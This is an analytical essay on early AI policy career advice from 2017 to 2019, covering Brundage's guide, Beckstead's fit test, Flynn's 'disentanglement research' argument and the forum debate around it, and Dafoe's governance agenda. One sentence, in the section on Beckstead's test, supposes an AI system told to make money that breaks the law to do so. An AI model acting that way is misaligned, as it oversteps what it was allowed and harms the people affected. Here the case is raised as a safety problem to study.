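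The preference is also in some tension with one of the attractions of AI policy. Wiblin's problem profile had presented policy research as a way to help for people without the mathematics for technical safety work. When Wiblin raised this in the interview, Brundage answered that policy was neither harder nor easier, only different. Yet he was most excited about newcomers with strong technical backgrounds, who could often have done safety research instead. The guide offered everyone else the longer route from policy to AI.

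### Testing one's fit

Brundage told Wiblin that there was no "clear algorithm" for finding out which path suited a person. He suggested reading some of the literature, talking to people in the field, looking at job advertisements and thinking about where one's background might fill a gap.

As a simpler test, Brundage recommended trying a few items from the guide's reading list, which runs from introductory videos and a White House report to *Superintelligence* and two AI textbooks. He wrote that finding everything on the list boring was "probably a bad sign", while finding the subject important, or seeing gaps one could fill, was "a great sign". He added that the heavier items mattered more for research than for practice, advocacy or recruitment.

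Psychologists have studied a related question, whether people perform better in jobs that match their interests. *Interest congruence and performance* (2017), a meta-analysis of 92 studies published a few months before the guide, found a moderate correlation of 0.32 between performance and the match between a person's interests and their work. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 60% of people with an above-average match will perform above average, compared with 50% if interests made no difference. Interest scores alone, without regard to the job, had a correlation of only 0.16 with performance.

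Interests may matter more while people are still learning. *Are you interested?*, an earlier meta-analysis of 74 studies, found a correlation of 0.14 between single interest scales and job performance, but 0.26 for performance in training. Interests are a poor guide to whether someone will enjoy a job. *Impact of Interest Congruence on Study Outcomes* cites a large meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.19 between interest fit and job satisfaction.

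These studies measured interests with questionnaires rather than reactions to a reading list, so they support Brundage's test only indirectly. They suggest that boredom is a reasonable ground for doubting one's fit but a weak reason to give up. "A great sign" is too strong for someone who only finds the subject important, because many such people would not be good at AI policy. Spotting a gap in the literature that one could fill is better evidence, since it takes some understanding. The test probably deterred few people, because anyone who had read a long career guide as far as its reading list was unlikely to find the whole list boring.

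### Beckstead's test

Beckstead's test, in the guide's first appendix, was much more demanding. He suggested that smart, very self-directed people with a strong interest in AI strategy spend between 50 and 500 hours trying to make progress on a question by themselves. He thought this was feasible because the field was so undeveloped. He also advised them to talk to as many people as possible who thought deeply about the subject.

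When asked which questions he most wanted answered, Beckstead gave three. The first was the "broad-scope deployment problem" of how to ensure that people deploy an AI system safely when it can act across many areas in ways that are hard to predict. The guide's example is a system told to make money that breaks the law to do so, although nobody foresaw this during testing. Second, he wanted someone to describe the most plausible scenarios for the arrival of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) and how companies, governments and researchers could respond to each. Third, he wanted a set of milestones on the way to transformative AI, with the probability of reaching each within 5, 10 and 15 years.

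A newcomer was not going to settle any of these in 500 hours. Beckstead would be most impressed by a paper that either gave a clear and comprehensive overview of one topic or explained a small part of it particularly well. He did not say what result should persuade someone to give up, or who should judge the paper. That is a serious omission in a test, because people who work alone on a vague question often can't tell whether the difficulty lies in the question or in themselves.

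At 40 hours a week, 50 hours takes a little over a week and 500 hours takes twelve and a half weeks. Someone with a full-time job who can spare ten hours a week would need between five weeks and almost a year. Most people could manage the short version, but a beginner might spend all 50 hours on *Superintelligence* and part of a textbook. The long version suits a student with a free summer and no need to earn, an academic who can choose their own topics, or someone with three months' savings. Beckstead separately advised people starting a career in AI policy to try independent work for "a few months", which is closer to the long version.

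He recognised that money was a problem and suggested applying for an EA Grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing Effective Altruism Grants* describes a new programme offering individuals up to £100,000 each, from a total of £500,000 for 2017. The Centre's *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, from September 2017, reports that 22 of 722 applications succeeded, about 3%, and another 11 were passed to Open Philanthropy. The applications covered all the movement's causes, so the success rate for AI policy may have been different.

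The selection rules did not favour beginners either. Other things being equal, the Centre for Effective Altruism preferred applicants who had already done good projects as volunteers, and many of the most promising applicants were already deeply involved in the movement. Volunteering takes free time, which someone who needed a grant was likely to lack. The Centre estimated that about a quarter of the projects it funded would not have happened otherwise. The other recipients would have spent less time on their projects and looked for other funders, taken paid work or gone into debt. The Centre has since closed the programme, according to its page *Effective Altruism Grants*.

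A funded doctorate would have been another way to pay for independent research, but few academics could supervise one. When the interviewer asked Beckstead for three possible supervisors, he named only Allan Dafoe. He also suggested doing a PhD at Oxford, even under an adviser with little background in the subject, and looking for chances to collaborate with FHI. Helen Toner, who had commented on the guide, suggested centres at UCLA, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Pennsylvania, where a self-directed person might work on AI policy, though probably only after a doctorate. The Centre's charitable rules did not let it use EA Grants to pay for master's or PhD study.

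Beckstead's test resembles what employers call a work sample, in which a candidate does part of the job. In 2017 work samples seemed to be among the best predictors of job performance, with an estimated correlation of 0.54. Sackett and colleagues later found flaws in such estimates, as they describe in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Employers see only the performance of people they hire, so researchers adjust the correlations to estimate what they would be for all applicants, and they had often made this adjustment incorrectly. According to Master-HR's *New study providing updated validity estimates*, the revised correlation is 0.33 for work samples, 0.40 for tests of job knowledge and 0.24 for interests.

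On these figures, people should learn somewhat more about their fit from a trial project than from their interest in the subject, though less than Beckstead could reasonably have believed at the time. The estimates come from tests that an employer sets and marks, so a newcomer would need an experienced researcher willing to criticise the paper. The project also tests only research ability. Someone who produced a dull overview of AI milestones might still be very good at getting a rule through a government department, and would learn this sooner from one of the internships Brundage recommended.

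## September 2017: the argument that most people could not yet contribute directly

When Flynn posted his advice, he had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He had met many talented people who wanted to work on AI policy, and he thought the field was making poor use of them. In the post, he tried to explain why and to tell them what to do in the meantime. He wrote in a personal capacity, called his views a best guess and said he would not be surprised if they changed. The forum's copy is now labelled "No longer endorsed". Twelve people, including Brundage and Dafoe, commented on drafts, and he recorded several of their disagreements in endnotes.

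### Research, implementation and operations

Flynn divided the work into AI strategy research, AI policy implementation and operations. Strategy research is the study of how humanity can best manage the arrival of very advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical aspects. Implementation means putting the findings into effect in governments, companies and nonprofits, for example by lobbying, allocating funds or running for office. Operations means building and running the organisations that employ the researchers and implementers.

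Jade Leung, who commented on a draft, pointed out that policy research had no place in this scheme. If strategists conclude that only a few developers should build the most powerful systems, someone still has to work out whether licences, patents or control over computing power would best achieve that before any official can start negotiating. This work is too specific to be strategy, and Flynn's "implementation" sounded to Leung more like building alliances and distributing resources. Flynn agreed that the gap was important and printed her comment, but kept his terms, which he described as tentative. He also quoted a draft by Dafoe that had a separate category for writing actual policies.

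The gap affects the argument because Flynn, in his summary, puts "concrete policy research" on hold along with implementation. A reader who wanted to compare licensing schemes might well have thought she was one of the researchers he was looking for, but by his account she would have had to wait.

### The bottleneck

Flynn began by claiming that the main questions in AI strategy are enormous, entangled and under-defined. His examples include how to prevent arms races, how openly to do research, how states could come to trust each other, and whether power over advanced AI will end up in one place or several. The questions are entangled because their answers depend on each other. For instance, whether a government should pay for more AI research depends on whether faster progress is good, which depends partly on who would be ahead and how careful they would be.

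Someone has to separate such questions and say what they mean before anyone can study them by ordinary methods. Flynn called this "disentanglement research", a term he made up for the post and described as squishy. He gave Nick Bostrom as an example of someone excellent at it. Flynn had tried it and failed, and he had watched much cleverer people struggle. He came to think of it as a particular aptitude, like one for mathematics or languages, that did not necessarily go with other talents. He found good work easy to recognise once it was finished, but the only useful sign he knew that a person could produce it was that they had done so before.

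He thought people should mostly avoid pushing for concrete policies until these researchers made progress. He did not know whether AI needed stricter or looser intellectual property law, whether a country should set up a national AI laboratory, or whether companies should be liable for accidents even if they had not been careless. Mistakes would be hard to correct, since a group that has just lobbied for one law cannot easily obtain the opposite one, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He also did not trust ordinary political instincts in this area. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that openness and competition law might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be good.

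From this he concluded that a large majority of interested people, even extremely talented ones, could not contribute directly in the near term. He thought even a little progress in disentanglement would be very valuable, because it would create work for "dozens or hundreds" of other researchers and implementers.

The evidence that this aptitude is rare comes from one recruiter's experience in a tiny field. Few people had tried this kind of research full time, so the small number who had succeeded is weak evidence of how many could. Flynn's reviewers accepted that such research existed, but some doubted that it was central to AI strategy at the time. He thought the disagreement was mainly about how many well-defined questions were left and how much the answers would help. If there were many questions that an economist or a lawyer could start on immediately, the field needed jobs and supervisors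 more than it needed people like Bostrom. Several of Brundage's sample questions in June look fairly well defined, including the one about AI and software flaws.

### What governments could already do

Flynn made an exception for a few "robust" recommendations, which he thought sensible despite the uncertainty. He thought governments should fund safety research, avoid arms races and commit to a common good principle (roughly, that advanced AI should benefit everyone). More tentatively, he suggested that governments jointly fund research projects that any state could join, based in fairly neutral countries.

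Flynn quoted Brundage's doubts about the joint projects. Brundage thought detailed proposals were unlikely to be robust because so much about strategy and the facts was unknown. Big new projects might also create more ways for information to leak and make AI more political than was desirable. Governments could instead give money and computing hardware to existing developers who let inspectors in. Brundage said this option had different advantages and drawbacks, but did not claim it was better.

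In the comments, Lee Sharkey discussed the same suggestion. He had found hardly any literature on joint government projects, although they were among the few tools that might plausibly prevent an international race. He thought the idea was really a high-priority research topic, which seems right, since Brundage could so quickly think of an alternative.

The three firmer recommendations are so general that few people would oppose them. An official who accepts that arms races are bad still has to decide what to do about military budgets and foreign researchers. Working that out is the kind of policy research that Leung could not find in Flynn's scheme.

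### What disentanglement would produce

Flynn said he was so bad at disentanglement that his best advice was to read around, find a topic and "do magic". So he borrowed explanations from Leung and another reviewer, Ben Garfinkel.

Garfinkel's example was the question of which scenarios for AI development are plausible and how their policy implications differ. AI might improve steadily and piecemeal, as industrial technology did during the industrial revolution, or it might jump from roughly its 2017 level to outperforming humans at nearly everything. He thought AI would probably not develop much like either. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, three well-known writers on the subject, had each described a different future and found it hard to explain their views to one another, partly because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were vague. With a good taxonomy of scenarios,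 people could say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C.

Garfinkel did not build the taxonomy, so this small one is invented to show what it would be for. A researcher might notice that disagreements about a "sudden" arrival of AI involve at least two questions: how fast the technology improves, and how many developers are near the front when it does. Separating these questions gives the scenarios below. The policies come from Flynn's list of open questions and Brundage's reply.

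| Scenario | Strict liability for accidents | Subsidies for developers who accept inspection | A national AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A.** Gradual progress, many developers | Useful, because small accidents come first and courts and insurers learn from them | Expensive, because there are many sites to inspect | Adds one more developer to a crowd |
| **B.** Gradual progress, few developers | Useful for the same reason | Practical, because there are few sites | May start a race between states |
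| **C.** Sudden jump by one developer | Of little use, because the first serious accident may be too big for anyone to pay for | Useful only if the inspectors are already there | May be the developer that jumps, so a great deal depends on its own caution |

If these entries are right, strict liability does some good in A and B and little harm in C, so a government could adopt it without knowing which scenario was coming. A national laboratory is riskier and might be worth postponing. Disentanglement also creates work for other people by producing smaller questions they can study. A lawyer could study whether strict liability made earlier industries safer, and an economist could estimate how many companies will be able to afford the computing power for the most advanced systems, which would help to predict whether A or B is more likely.

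Leung described possible outputs more abstractly, such as a model of part of the field that shows its components and how they affect each other, or a future scenario broken down into hypotheses that do not overlap and leave nothing out. The table above fails that last standard because it omits a sudden jump by several developers at once. A critic who noticed this could add a row for it and ask whether inspections would still work.

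Garfinkel mentioned a related problem, that nearer issues, such as autonomous weapons, were connected to those that would arise as AI approached human abilities. He asked whether anyone could cleanly separate the two in a given scenario. Brundage had organised much of his June guide around that separation, though with reservations, and abandoned it by 2019.

### Expertise the field could use at once

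People without a record of disentanglement could still help immediately if they had certain expertise. Flynn wanted people who knew Mandarin, Chinese politics or China's machine learning researchers. He also wanted specialists in international relations, especially in cooperation, international law, institutional design and the history of transformative technologies. He also listed high-level experience in policy, diplomacy or defence; forecasting; quantitative social science, such as economics or survey analysis; and law or policy.

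This list is narrower and less technical than the list of subjects in the June guide. Brundage had been particularly excited about AI researchers moving into policy, but Flynn did not include computer science among the skills he wanted for strategy research or the subjects he thought most useful for implementation. His list begins with China, which the guide hardly mentioned as a subject of study, though he did not explain the order or say whether it was a ranking. His reason for choosing these subjects was that people with this background could shed light on arms races, diplomatic coordination and the likely timing of AI.

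Flynn asked anyone who was a good fit to write to him, even if they did not want to leave their current work or join FHI, because remote positions were possible and he could refer people elsewhere. He also advertised two research jobs at FHI, with a deadline two days after the post. He advised people unsure of their skill at disentanglement to pick a difficult question, try to make progress on it and send in the result if it went well. This is much the same as Beckstead's test, except that Flynn set no question or number of hours, saying that the vagueness of the task was part of what it tested.

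### The case for operations

Operations was not among the four roles in the June guide, and Flynn thought people badly neglected it. FHI alone had to fill four operations posts in the next few months, a large number for such a small institute, and similar organisations were short of staff too. He considered this shortage a smaller problem than the lack of disentanglement, but thought it made that problem worse. FHI could not easily build a research group without people to manage it, and a shortage of managers might later delay implementation too.

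Flynn wanted experienced managers and administrators for the senior posts. The junior ones were for recent graduates who had run projects or student groups and wanted to spend a few years in the field before graduate school. They would learn about AI strategy, find out what they were good at and make contacts. Flynn had come to FHI this way about two years earlier, when he flew from the United States at four days' notice for a three-week contract as a temporary office manager. He warned that his case was probably not typical, because he already had a strong CV.

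One reviewer thought it unhealthy for an institution when highly qualified people took junior operations jobs hoping to move straight into research. Flynn considered this at least plausible and told readers to treat a junior post as a way to learn and contribute rather than a quick route to a research job. He also recommended operations as a permanent career.

He said little about what the work involved. A commenter who broadly agreed with the post asked what an operations job looked like day to day and why nobody was filling the vacancies, and said the uncertainty made such jobs less appealing. Another of Flynn's reviewers thought the field desperately needed new institutions to house its researchers, but that nobody could know which ones to build until the researchers had answered more of the basic questions. If so, an able administrator in 2017 could certainly help FHI hire and house more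 people, but was less likely to know what else to build.

### Preparing for mobilisation

That left most people, who had none of the skills in demand and did not want to work in operations. Flynn did not want them to lose interest. He expected the right strategy to become clear eventually, suddenly creating a need for thousands of hours of lobbying, drafting and negotiation, perhaps in a very short time. People who already held influential positions would be useful then.

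Flynn thought people should prepare while they waited for the strategy to become clear, because careers take time to build. Suppose it takes eight years to reach an influential post, the strategy becomes clear after ten years, and governments make the important decisions during the two years after that. Someone who starts a career now is ready with two years to spare, while someone who waits for the strategy to become clear is ready after 18 years, six years too late. With very fast AI progress, governments might start making those decisions after three years, and then neither person would be ready. Flynn did not deal with that case separately, though he said that the length of the window for influencing decisions depended on when advanced AI arrived.

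He still recommended Brundage's guide, and much of his advice would have been familiar to its readers. He advised people to do well at university, go to graduate school, take relevant internships and build career capital. He thought it especially useful to seek influential roles in government, above all the US federal government, even if the chance of success was low. 80,000 Hours was then experimenting with a career coach who would specialise in this. He also mentioned electoral politics, congressional and other political staff jobs, grantmaking, communications, and policy work at technology companies.

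Brundage had also put research ahead of long-term practice, but Flynn saw this priority as a reason for most people to avoid making concrete proposals altogether. He thought that advocating the wrong thing could do lasting damage, a risk for which the June guide had only advised caution. He was also more pessimistic about entry into research, because he doubted that experience in another field was good evidence of the aptitude he sought.

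He put more weight on the effective altruism movement. He told readers to go to its meetings and conferences, read its newsletters and forums, and help turn AI policy into a sub-community with "a strong self-reinforcing career network". This makes sense if people in many offices will one day have to act together at short notice. But someone in Washington who spends her evenings at effective altruist meetings has less time for the colleagues whose support she will need to get anything adopted.

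Flynn also said little about what people in influential jobs should do before the strategy was clear. For example, a Senate aide whose senator asks about liability for AI accidents has to recommend something or let another aide do it, even if researchers have not settled the question.

### Whether waiting was safe

The most detailed criticism of waiting came from klevanoff, a commenter who claimed an "inside vantage point" on policy (*All of klevanoff's Comments + Replies*). The commenter agreed with most of the post but thought that effective altruists should question their consensus against acting early. klevanoff argued that AI strategy consists largely of problems that may never have a certain answer, so at some point more research stops being worthwhile. Meanwhile, other people, mostly less careful ones, will get their own policies adopted and gain the reputation and contacts that come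 from being first.

Governments were already interested in AI. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had set up an AI programme and was hiring. Vladimir Putin had spoken that month about AI's strategic importance, and klevanoff reported that officials in Washington had noticed, though they had shown little interest when the Go-playing program AlphaGo beat human champions. If effective altruists stayed silent, governments would still make AI policy, but with less thought.

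Flynn's point about path dependence also counts against waiting. Early laws may be hard to reverse no matter who shapes them, so waiting avoids a bad precedent only if nobody else is about to set one.

The disagreement depends on how likely someone else is to settle a policy question badly while research continues. In a rough calculation, settling the question correctly is worth 10 units and settling it wrongly is worth −10. Acting now, with a 60% chance of being right, is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 units. Five years of research might raise that chance to 90%, which would make acting then worth 8 units if the question is still open. If there is a 20% chance that someone else will have settled it badly by then, waiting is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 10 = 4.4 units, and Flynn is right. If there is a 50% chance, waiting is worth −1 unit, and his critic is right. Waiting and acting now are worth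 the same when the chance is one in three.

Nobody had measured these numbers, and they surely differ between questions. In September 2017, for example, legislation on driverless cars was much more likely to come soon than a treaty on superhuman AI. Jack Clark's 2019 remarks about politicians' interest in legislating somewhat support the prediction that AI would not stay neglected for long.

In the comment, klevanoff also gave positive reasons to start early. Whoever first explained AI to policymakers could present it as a safety problem before others presented it as a military opportunity. A published proposal would attract critics who might improve it, usually long before anyone adopted it. Reversible early mistakes would teach people something while the stakes were still low. But klevanoff conceded that people might not know in advance which mistakes were reversible, and ended by saying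 that the comment was not a call for immediate action.

WillPearson, another forum user, replied with a compromise. He said politicians thought of AI in two phases and were preparing only for the present one, in which narrow systems might put many people out of work. He suggested that people who cared about more general AI could work on narrow AI policy now, build a reputation, keep in touch with the disentanglers and pass on their recommendations once those were ready. He added that getting narrow AI policy right would be valuable anyway, since mass unemployment could destabilise countries. This plan gives the Senate aide something to do now, and it resembles Brundage's advice to use short-term issues as preparation. It also carries the risk Flynn described, that a law on today's systems may constrain what governments can do about later ones.

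Another doubt was whether the bottleneck would ever end. Flynn wanted people to wait "until the overall strategic picture is clear" but didn't say how they would know when it was. One commenter wondered whether it would be better to start making policy, see what happened and improve it, particularly because some opportunities might last only one to five years. About three years after the post, another reader asked Flynn how disentanglement was going and whether there were now more chances to work in the field.

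### Learning institutions from inside

Another commenter in the thread doubted that disentanglers had the right knowledge. The commenter argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which people may understand better by working in them than by theorising about them. The commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, said that if ten clever effective altruists drew up a neat, exhaustive set of hypotheses about it, as Leung had suggested doing for AI, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes.

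The objection applies to the invented table of scenarios, which includes the claim that courts and insurers learn from small accidents. The theorist who wrote it may have no experience with either. Flynn had asked for people with high-level experience in policy and defence, so he did not think that pure theory was enough. But he wanted them as additional experts, while the critic thought that such experience might matter more than conceptual skill. Both would have sent most readers into government, but Flynn hoped they would be able to act on a strategy when it came, while the critic hoped they would learn enough to help write it.

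Neither had much evidence. Some questions on Flynn's list can be studied theoretically, such as how far an arms race depends on each side knowing what the other has built. Others plainly need someone who has worked inside the institution, such as whether a company would really let inspectors see its newest system.

### Finding people with the skill

Several readers complained that they could not tell what disentanglement was. Sharkey thought the concept valid but said it needed some disentangling itself, given how much depended on it. He asked for examples from outside AI strategy. Another reader had searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for the term, which was invented for the post, and found nothing. This reader wanted three examples with short summaries and a list of open questions, and warned that newcomers would not attempt a kind of research they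 could not picture.

One answer in the thread compared disentanglement to very good analytic philosophy, and gave Thomas Schelling's work on nuclear strategy and Ronald Coase's in economics as examples. These examples are a better guide to the term than its definition. Schelling showed that a threat may work better if the person making it has no way to back out, and other scholars could then look for cases and exceptions. But Schelling and Coase are two of the most celebrated social scientists of the twentieth century, and a graduate student could hardly be expected to compare herself with them and decide to apply.

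Another complaint was that Flynn's post could discourage the people whose attention it drew to the problem. One commenter found the argument compelling and concluded that he or she was probably not a good disentanglement researcher. The commenter proposed that a proven researcher such as Bostrom set an under-defined question for a one- or two-page essay, and that someone grade the answers. Many people would happily spend an afternoon on it, and if Flynn was right that good work is easy to recognise, most of the marking would be quick.

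Flynn had tried to prevent this reaction. He said several times that readers should not be discouraged and that people in the field wanted them, and he invited borderline candidates to apply in case they had misjudged themselves. But this encouragement is not much use to someone who cannot find out how good she is. An essay test would have taken little effort, although an afternoon's work may not show who can spend months on a confused question without losing track of their reasoning.

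A different commenter suspected that the way effective altruists talked about AI made original thinking harder, because people are less playful with ideas when they hear that the problem is urgent and almost unimaginably large, that brilliant people have failed at it, and that a few famous names dominate the discussion. The commenter, who admitted to not having properly reviewed the research on creativity, suggested that small mixed teams, each with perhaps a machine learning expert, a game theorist and a historian, work separately to see whether they agreed. Agreement between these teams would be better evidence than agreement among people who had all read the same newsletters. The proposal fits poorly with Flynn's hope for a close-knit community, but its point about evidence is sound even if the commenter is wrong about the psychology.

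The term stayed in use despite criticism. On 22 June 2019 a forum user called nonzerosum, who had been using it a lot, posted *How would you define disentanglement research* to have something to link to. The post collects several definitions, including Flynn's. The most memorable is Helen Toner's, "structuring concrete agendas out of an amorphous blob of worries". Unlike Flynn's, it describes what the researcher starts with and what she should end up with. The forum's wiki entry, *Disentanglement research*, nevertheless uses Flynn's wording.

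### Strategy research in June 2019

Two days before that question, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson had published *A case for strategy research*, a fuller defence of doing research before acting. They wrote it for Convergence, an organisation that studies how to reduce existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They cited Flynn's post as a sign that many people shared their view of how uncertain the right strategy was.

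They defined strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". They placed it between values research, which is about what the goal should be, and tactics research, which is about how to carry out a strategy, for instance how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments on AI. Implementation comes after all three. The tactics level fills the gap Leung had found in Flynn's scheme, and in a footnote they suggested, without much confidence, that "AI policy" might belong there. In January 2020 MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues continued the series with *Four components of strategy research*, where they described a strategy as a set of interventions that people coordinate and put in sequence.

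Rozendal and colleagues also explained why disentanglement should matter most at the beginning. They expected the total value of research at each level to follow an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first because the problems are vague and the field is unorganised, so someone has to identify the central questions and clarify the concepts. It speeds up as each good result raises new questions, then slows when the remaining questions are minor or intractable. Further effort then does more good one level down, in tactics or implementation. They thought some people should nevertheless already be doing tactics research and even implementation, partly so that the field could respond faster when strategists had something to offer.

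They used the curve to answer the complaint that effective altruists talk too much and do too little. They said the movement was still early on the curve and would act more as it learned more. This is a better answer than Flynn's because it describes what should happen to research as the field matures, which a reader could check. But the curve is a hypothesis, and the article offers no data on the value of past strategy research. A field making no progress would also look, for some years, like one in its slow early phase.

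They listed conditions under which their advice would be wrong. Strategy research takes time to become useful, so it is less valuable if human-level AI is close. It may also be less valuable if enough is already known and the shortage is of people able to act on it. If others are about to take steps that are hard to reverse, such as adopting premature national AI policies, it may be necessary to intervene and limit the damage, a point klevanoff made. They added that researchers might exaggerate the uncertainty and so hold back careful people, leaving careless ones to take the lead.

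A commenter named Max questioned how much anyone can learn before acting. In reply, one of the authors withdrew part of the article's warning about "interacting" with the world too early, saying they should have written "affecting" or "changing". He considered it valuable and not very risky to work inside a government and observe how it operates, as long as one does not attempt big changes without understanding the strategy. With that correction, the case for doing research first is compatible with the advice to learn institutions from inside, and the people Flynn advised to enter government can learn how it works while they wait.

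Max remained sceptical of the research itself. He thought this kind of work had already found almost all the major considerations it could reliably find, and told the authors they could prove him wrong by producing valuable results within the next few years. They said they hoped to, but that foundational research might need time.

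## 2018: AI policy becomes a priority path with its own research agenda

A year after Flynn told most people that they could not yet contribute directly, 80,000 Hours was encouraging suitable readers to go directly into AI policy. In 2018 it published an article on the careers it thought had the most impact, with an updated list of "priority paths", the roles it most wanted people to fill. The list included AI policy, AI safety research and operations management. In its notes to the December 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours called the article probably the most important thing it had released that year, because its views on the best paths had not been clear before.

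80,000 Hours gave no month for the list. AI policy may have been on an earlier version, since the word "updated" implies that there was one and the organisation described only two paths as new in 2018: operations management, which Flynn had recommended, and work as a China specialist.

The paths also affected how 80,000 Hours measured its own success. It recorded career changes that people attributed to its advice and rated most of them 1, 10 or 100 by their expected benefit. A person who became an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI typically counted as 100, and someone with roughly a 10% chance of getting that far counted as 10. Many people in entry-level policy jobs also counted as 10, though 80,000 Hours could raise their ratings later. For the highest ratings, it typically asked donors and organisations in the field to estimate the benefit.

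80,000 Hours also wrote that it now emphasized entering a priority path directly more than taking a detour to build flexible career capital. Brundage had suggested such a detour to people without clear credentials. The two recommendations overlap, since a junior job in Congress could count as either preparation or the first step on the path.

### The entry on AI policy

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours posted a copy of the path's description, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, on the EA Forum on 9 November 2021 (Todd, 2021). The copy mixes older and newer text, so none of its exact wording can safely be dated to 2018. It recommends the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank that opened in 2019, and it mentions that GovAI was hiring "as of December 2021", so someone edited it even after Todd posted it. The advice on degrees is probably older,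 since it matches what 80,000 Hours reported learning about AI policy careers during 2018.

In the entry, 80,000 Hours named three challenges: sharing the benefits of powerful AI broadly, keeping AI from worsening military competition, and getting the groups developing it to cooperate on safety. Experts would do two overlapping kinds of work, research and implementation. Research meant developing both strategy and policy proposals, so it included the policy research that Leung had found missing from Flynn's scheme.

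80,000 Hours estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, but only "a handful" of researchers worked on strategy or on AI policy with a long-term perspective. It gave no separate figure for implementation. The estimate looks outdated for 2021 and was low even for 2018, when Dafoe said GovAI alone had almost a dozen people. As in Brundage's guide, the smaller number of people in policy made it look like the better choice for the next person entering the field.

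That conclusion holds only if the field could use another person, which the entry gives reasons to doubt. Mentors and open positions were scarce, and 80,000 Hours wrote that until recently it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people. Policy positions, however, could absorb hundreds of people. Someone who failed to get a research job could therefore take a policy post, or keep building expertise until the field was more developed.

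For graduate study, 80,000 Hours recommended machine learning first, for anyone who could get into a top-10 computer science school. Otherwise it recommended law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for future researchers, or strategic studies for those interested in implementation. Its preference for machine learning was closer to Brundage's enthusiasm for technical backgrounds than to Flynn's list, which left out computer science. Readers could also start with a job at a leading AI company, especially DeepMind or OpenAI, or a general entry-level post such as a think tank internship or a place on a politician's staff.

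80,000 Hours advised people to spend their first few years learning about the issues and how government works, meeting key people and doing research, "rather than pushing for a specific proposal". Like Brundage, it worried about accidental harm, and it cited the unilateralist's curse, in which many people can each act alone and the one who most overestimates an idea's merits is likely to go ahead. If ten people independently consider lobbying for a harmful law, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one lobbies for it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Consulting the other nine first would usually prevent the mistake, which is one reason 80,000 Hours wanted people who were willing to work with others.

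### Dafoe's research agenda

Flynn's readers had asked for a list of open questions. Dafoe, who by then directed GovAI at Oxford, published a long one in his research agenda, *AI Governance*, on 27 August 2018. He had a first draft in July 2017, two months before Flynn's post, so he did not begin it as a reply, but it gave those readers much of what they had asked for. In its annual report for 2018, GovAI described the field as "in its infancy" and the agenda as the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to it.

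Dafoe used the term "AI governance" for roughly what Flynn had called AI strategy. He divided the field into three clusters and explained them by comparing the work to planning a new city.

| Cluster | In the city | Expertise Dafoe wanted |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical landscape:** what AI may be able to do, when, and how hard it will be to make safe | The price and strength of steel | AI, economic modelling, statistics, forecasting, the history of technology, neuroscience and evolution |
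| **AI politics:** how companies, governments, researchers and the public will compete and cooperate | The conflicting aims of developers, residents and businesses | Domestic politics, international relations and national security |
| **Ideal governance:** what people should build if they can cooperate | The best master plan, with its laws and norms | Ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion, and the design of political institutions |

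One question in the technical cluster is how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, time, talent and computing power. Dafoe grouped existing opinions by whether they expect preventing a catastrophe to add 1–10%, 10–100% or more than 100% to the cost of developing a system. If safety is cheap and barely reduces performance, governments may not need radical new institutions. But companies will be tempted to skip it if it is expensive and the first developer to finish gains a great deal, which would make governing AI much harder.

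In the politics cluster, Dafoe asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead, and found this plausible. A company with a one-month lead cannot spend two months on tests without losing its place. But he also cited an economic model in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. A game theorist could examine which assumptions produce each result, and a historian could compare them with the nuclear arms race or patent races.

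One question in ideal governance is which arrangement could prevent new extreme risks while infringing as little as possible on people's freedom. Dafoe thought safety might require central control of AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down. Totalitarians could seize such powers, so a good design would also have to guard against that. Political scientists had long studied how constitutions divide and limit power, and he wanted the field to recruit them instead of trying to "reinvent good governance".

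Dafoe wrote for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritised extreme risks, including many effective altruists. He invited experts to contribute short reviews of topics he had neglected, and warned newcomers that it could take several months to get up to speed. He deliberately gave no strong advice on which questions to work on first. He suggested that researchers consider a question's importance, tractability and neglectedness along with their own skills and interests, but said that perhaps the simplest rule was to begin with whatever most grabbed them and "start furiously working".

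### Dafoe's career advice

Dafoe gave more practical advice to Wiblin in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), a podcast interview that 80,000 Hours published on 18 May 2018. They probably recorded it late in 2017, since Dafoe referred to current technology as "2017 AI". He agreed with Flynn that disentanglement research seemed the highest priority, but added that it was hard to do at scale. He said that people who thought they might be good at it should try. He also thought the field had identified enough tractable questions for "normal science", the ordinary research that people can do once a problem is well defined.

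Dafoe wanted to match people to the parts of the field where they had a comparative advantage, rather than direct everyone to the single most important question. He advised them to read widely, attend events and look for a self-contained project. One of his examples was the history of attempts at international cooperation over technology, such as the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. Dafoe largely blamed Stalin and the Soviet Union for its failure, so he did not consider it a clean test of whether such control could work. A historian who disagreed could make that a research topic. CERN, the International Space Station and nuclear fusion research offered other comparisons.

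He thought much of this work might be possible in ordinary university departments. Few professors studied very advanced AI, but a student could present it as a case of a familiar subject, such as the governance of emerging technologies or industrial policy. At Oxford and Yale he had found professors willing to supervise students who did this. In the June 2017 guide, Beckstead had been able to name only Dafoe as a supervisor. Political scientists objected that researchers cannot run experiments on the future and have little data about it. Dafoe replied that the question should determine the method, though examiners may not accept that argument.

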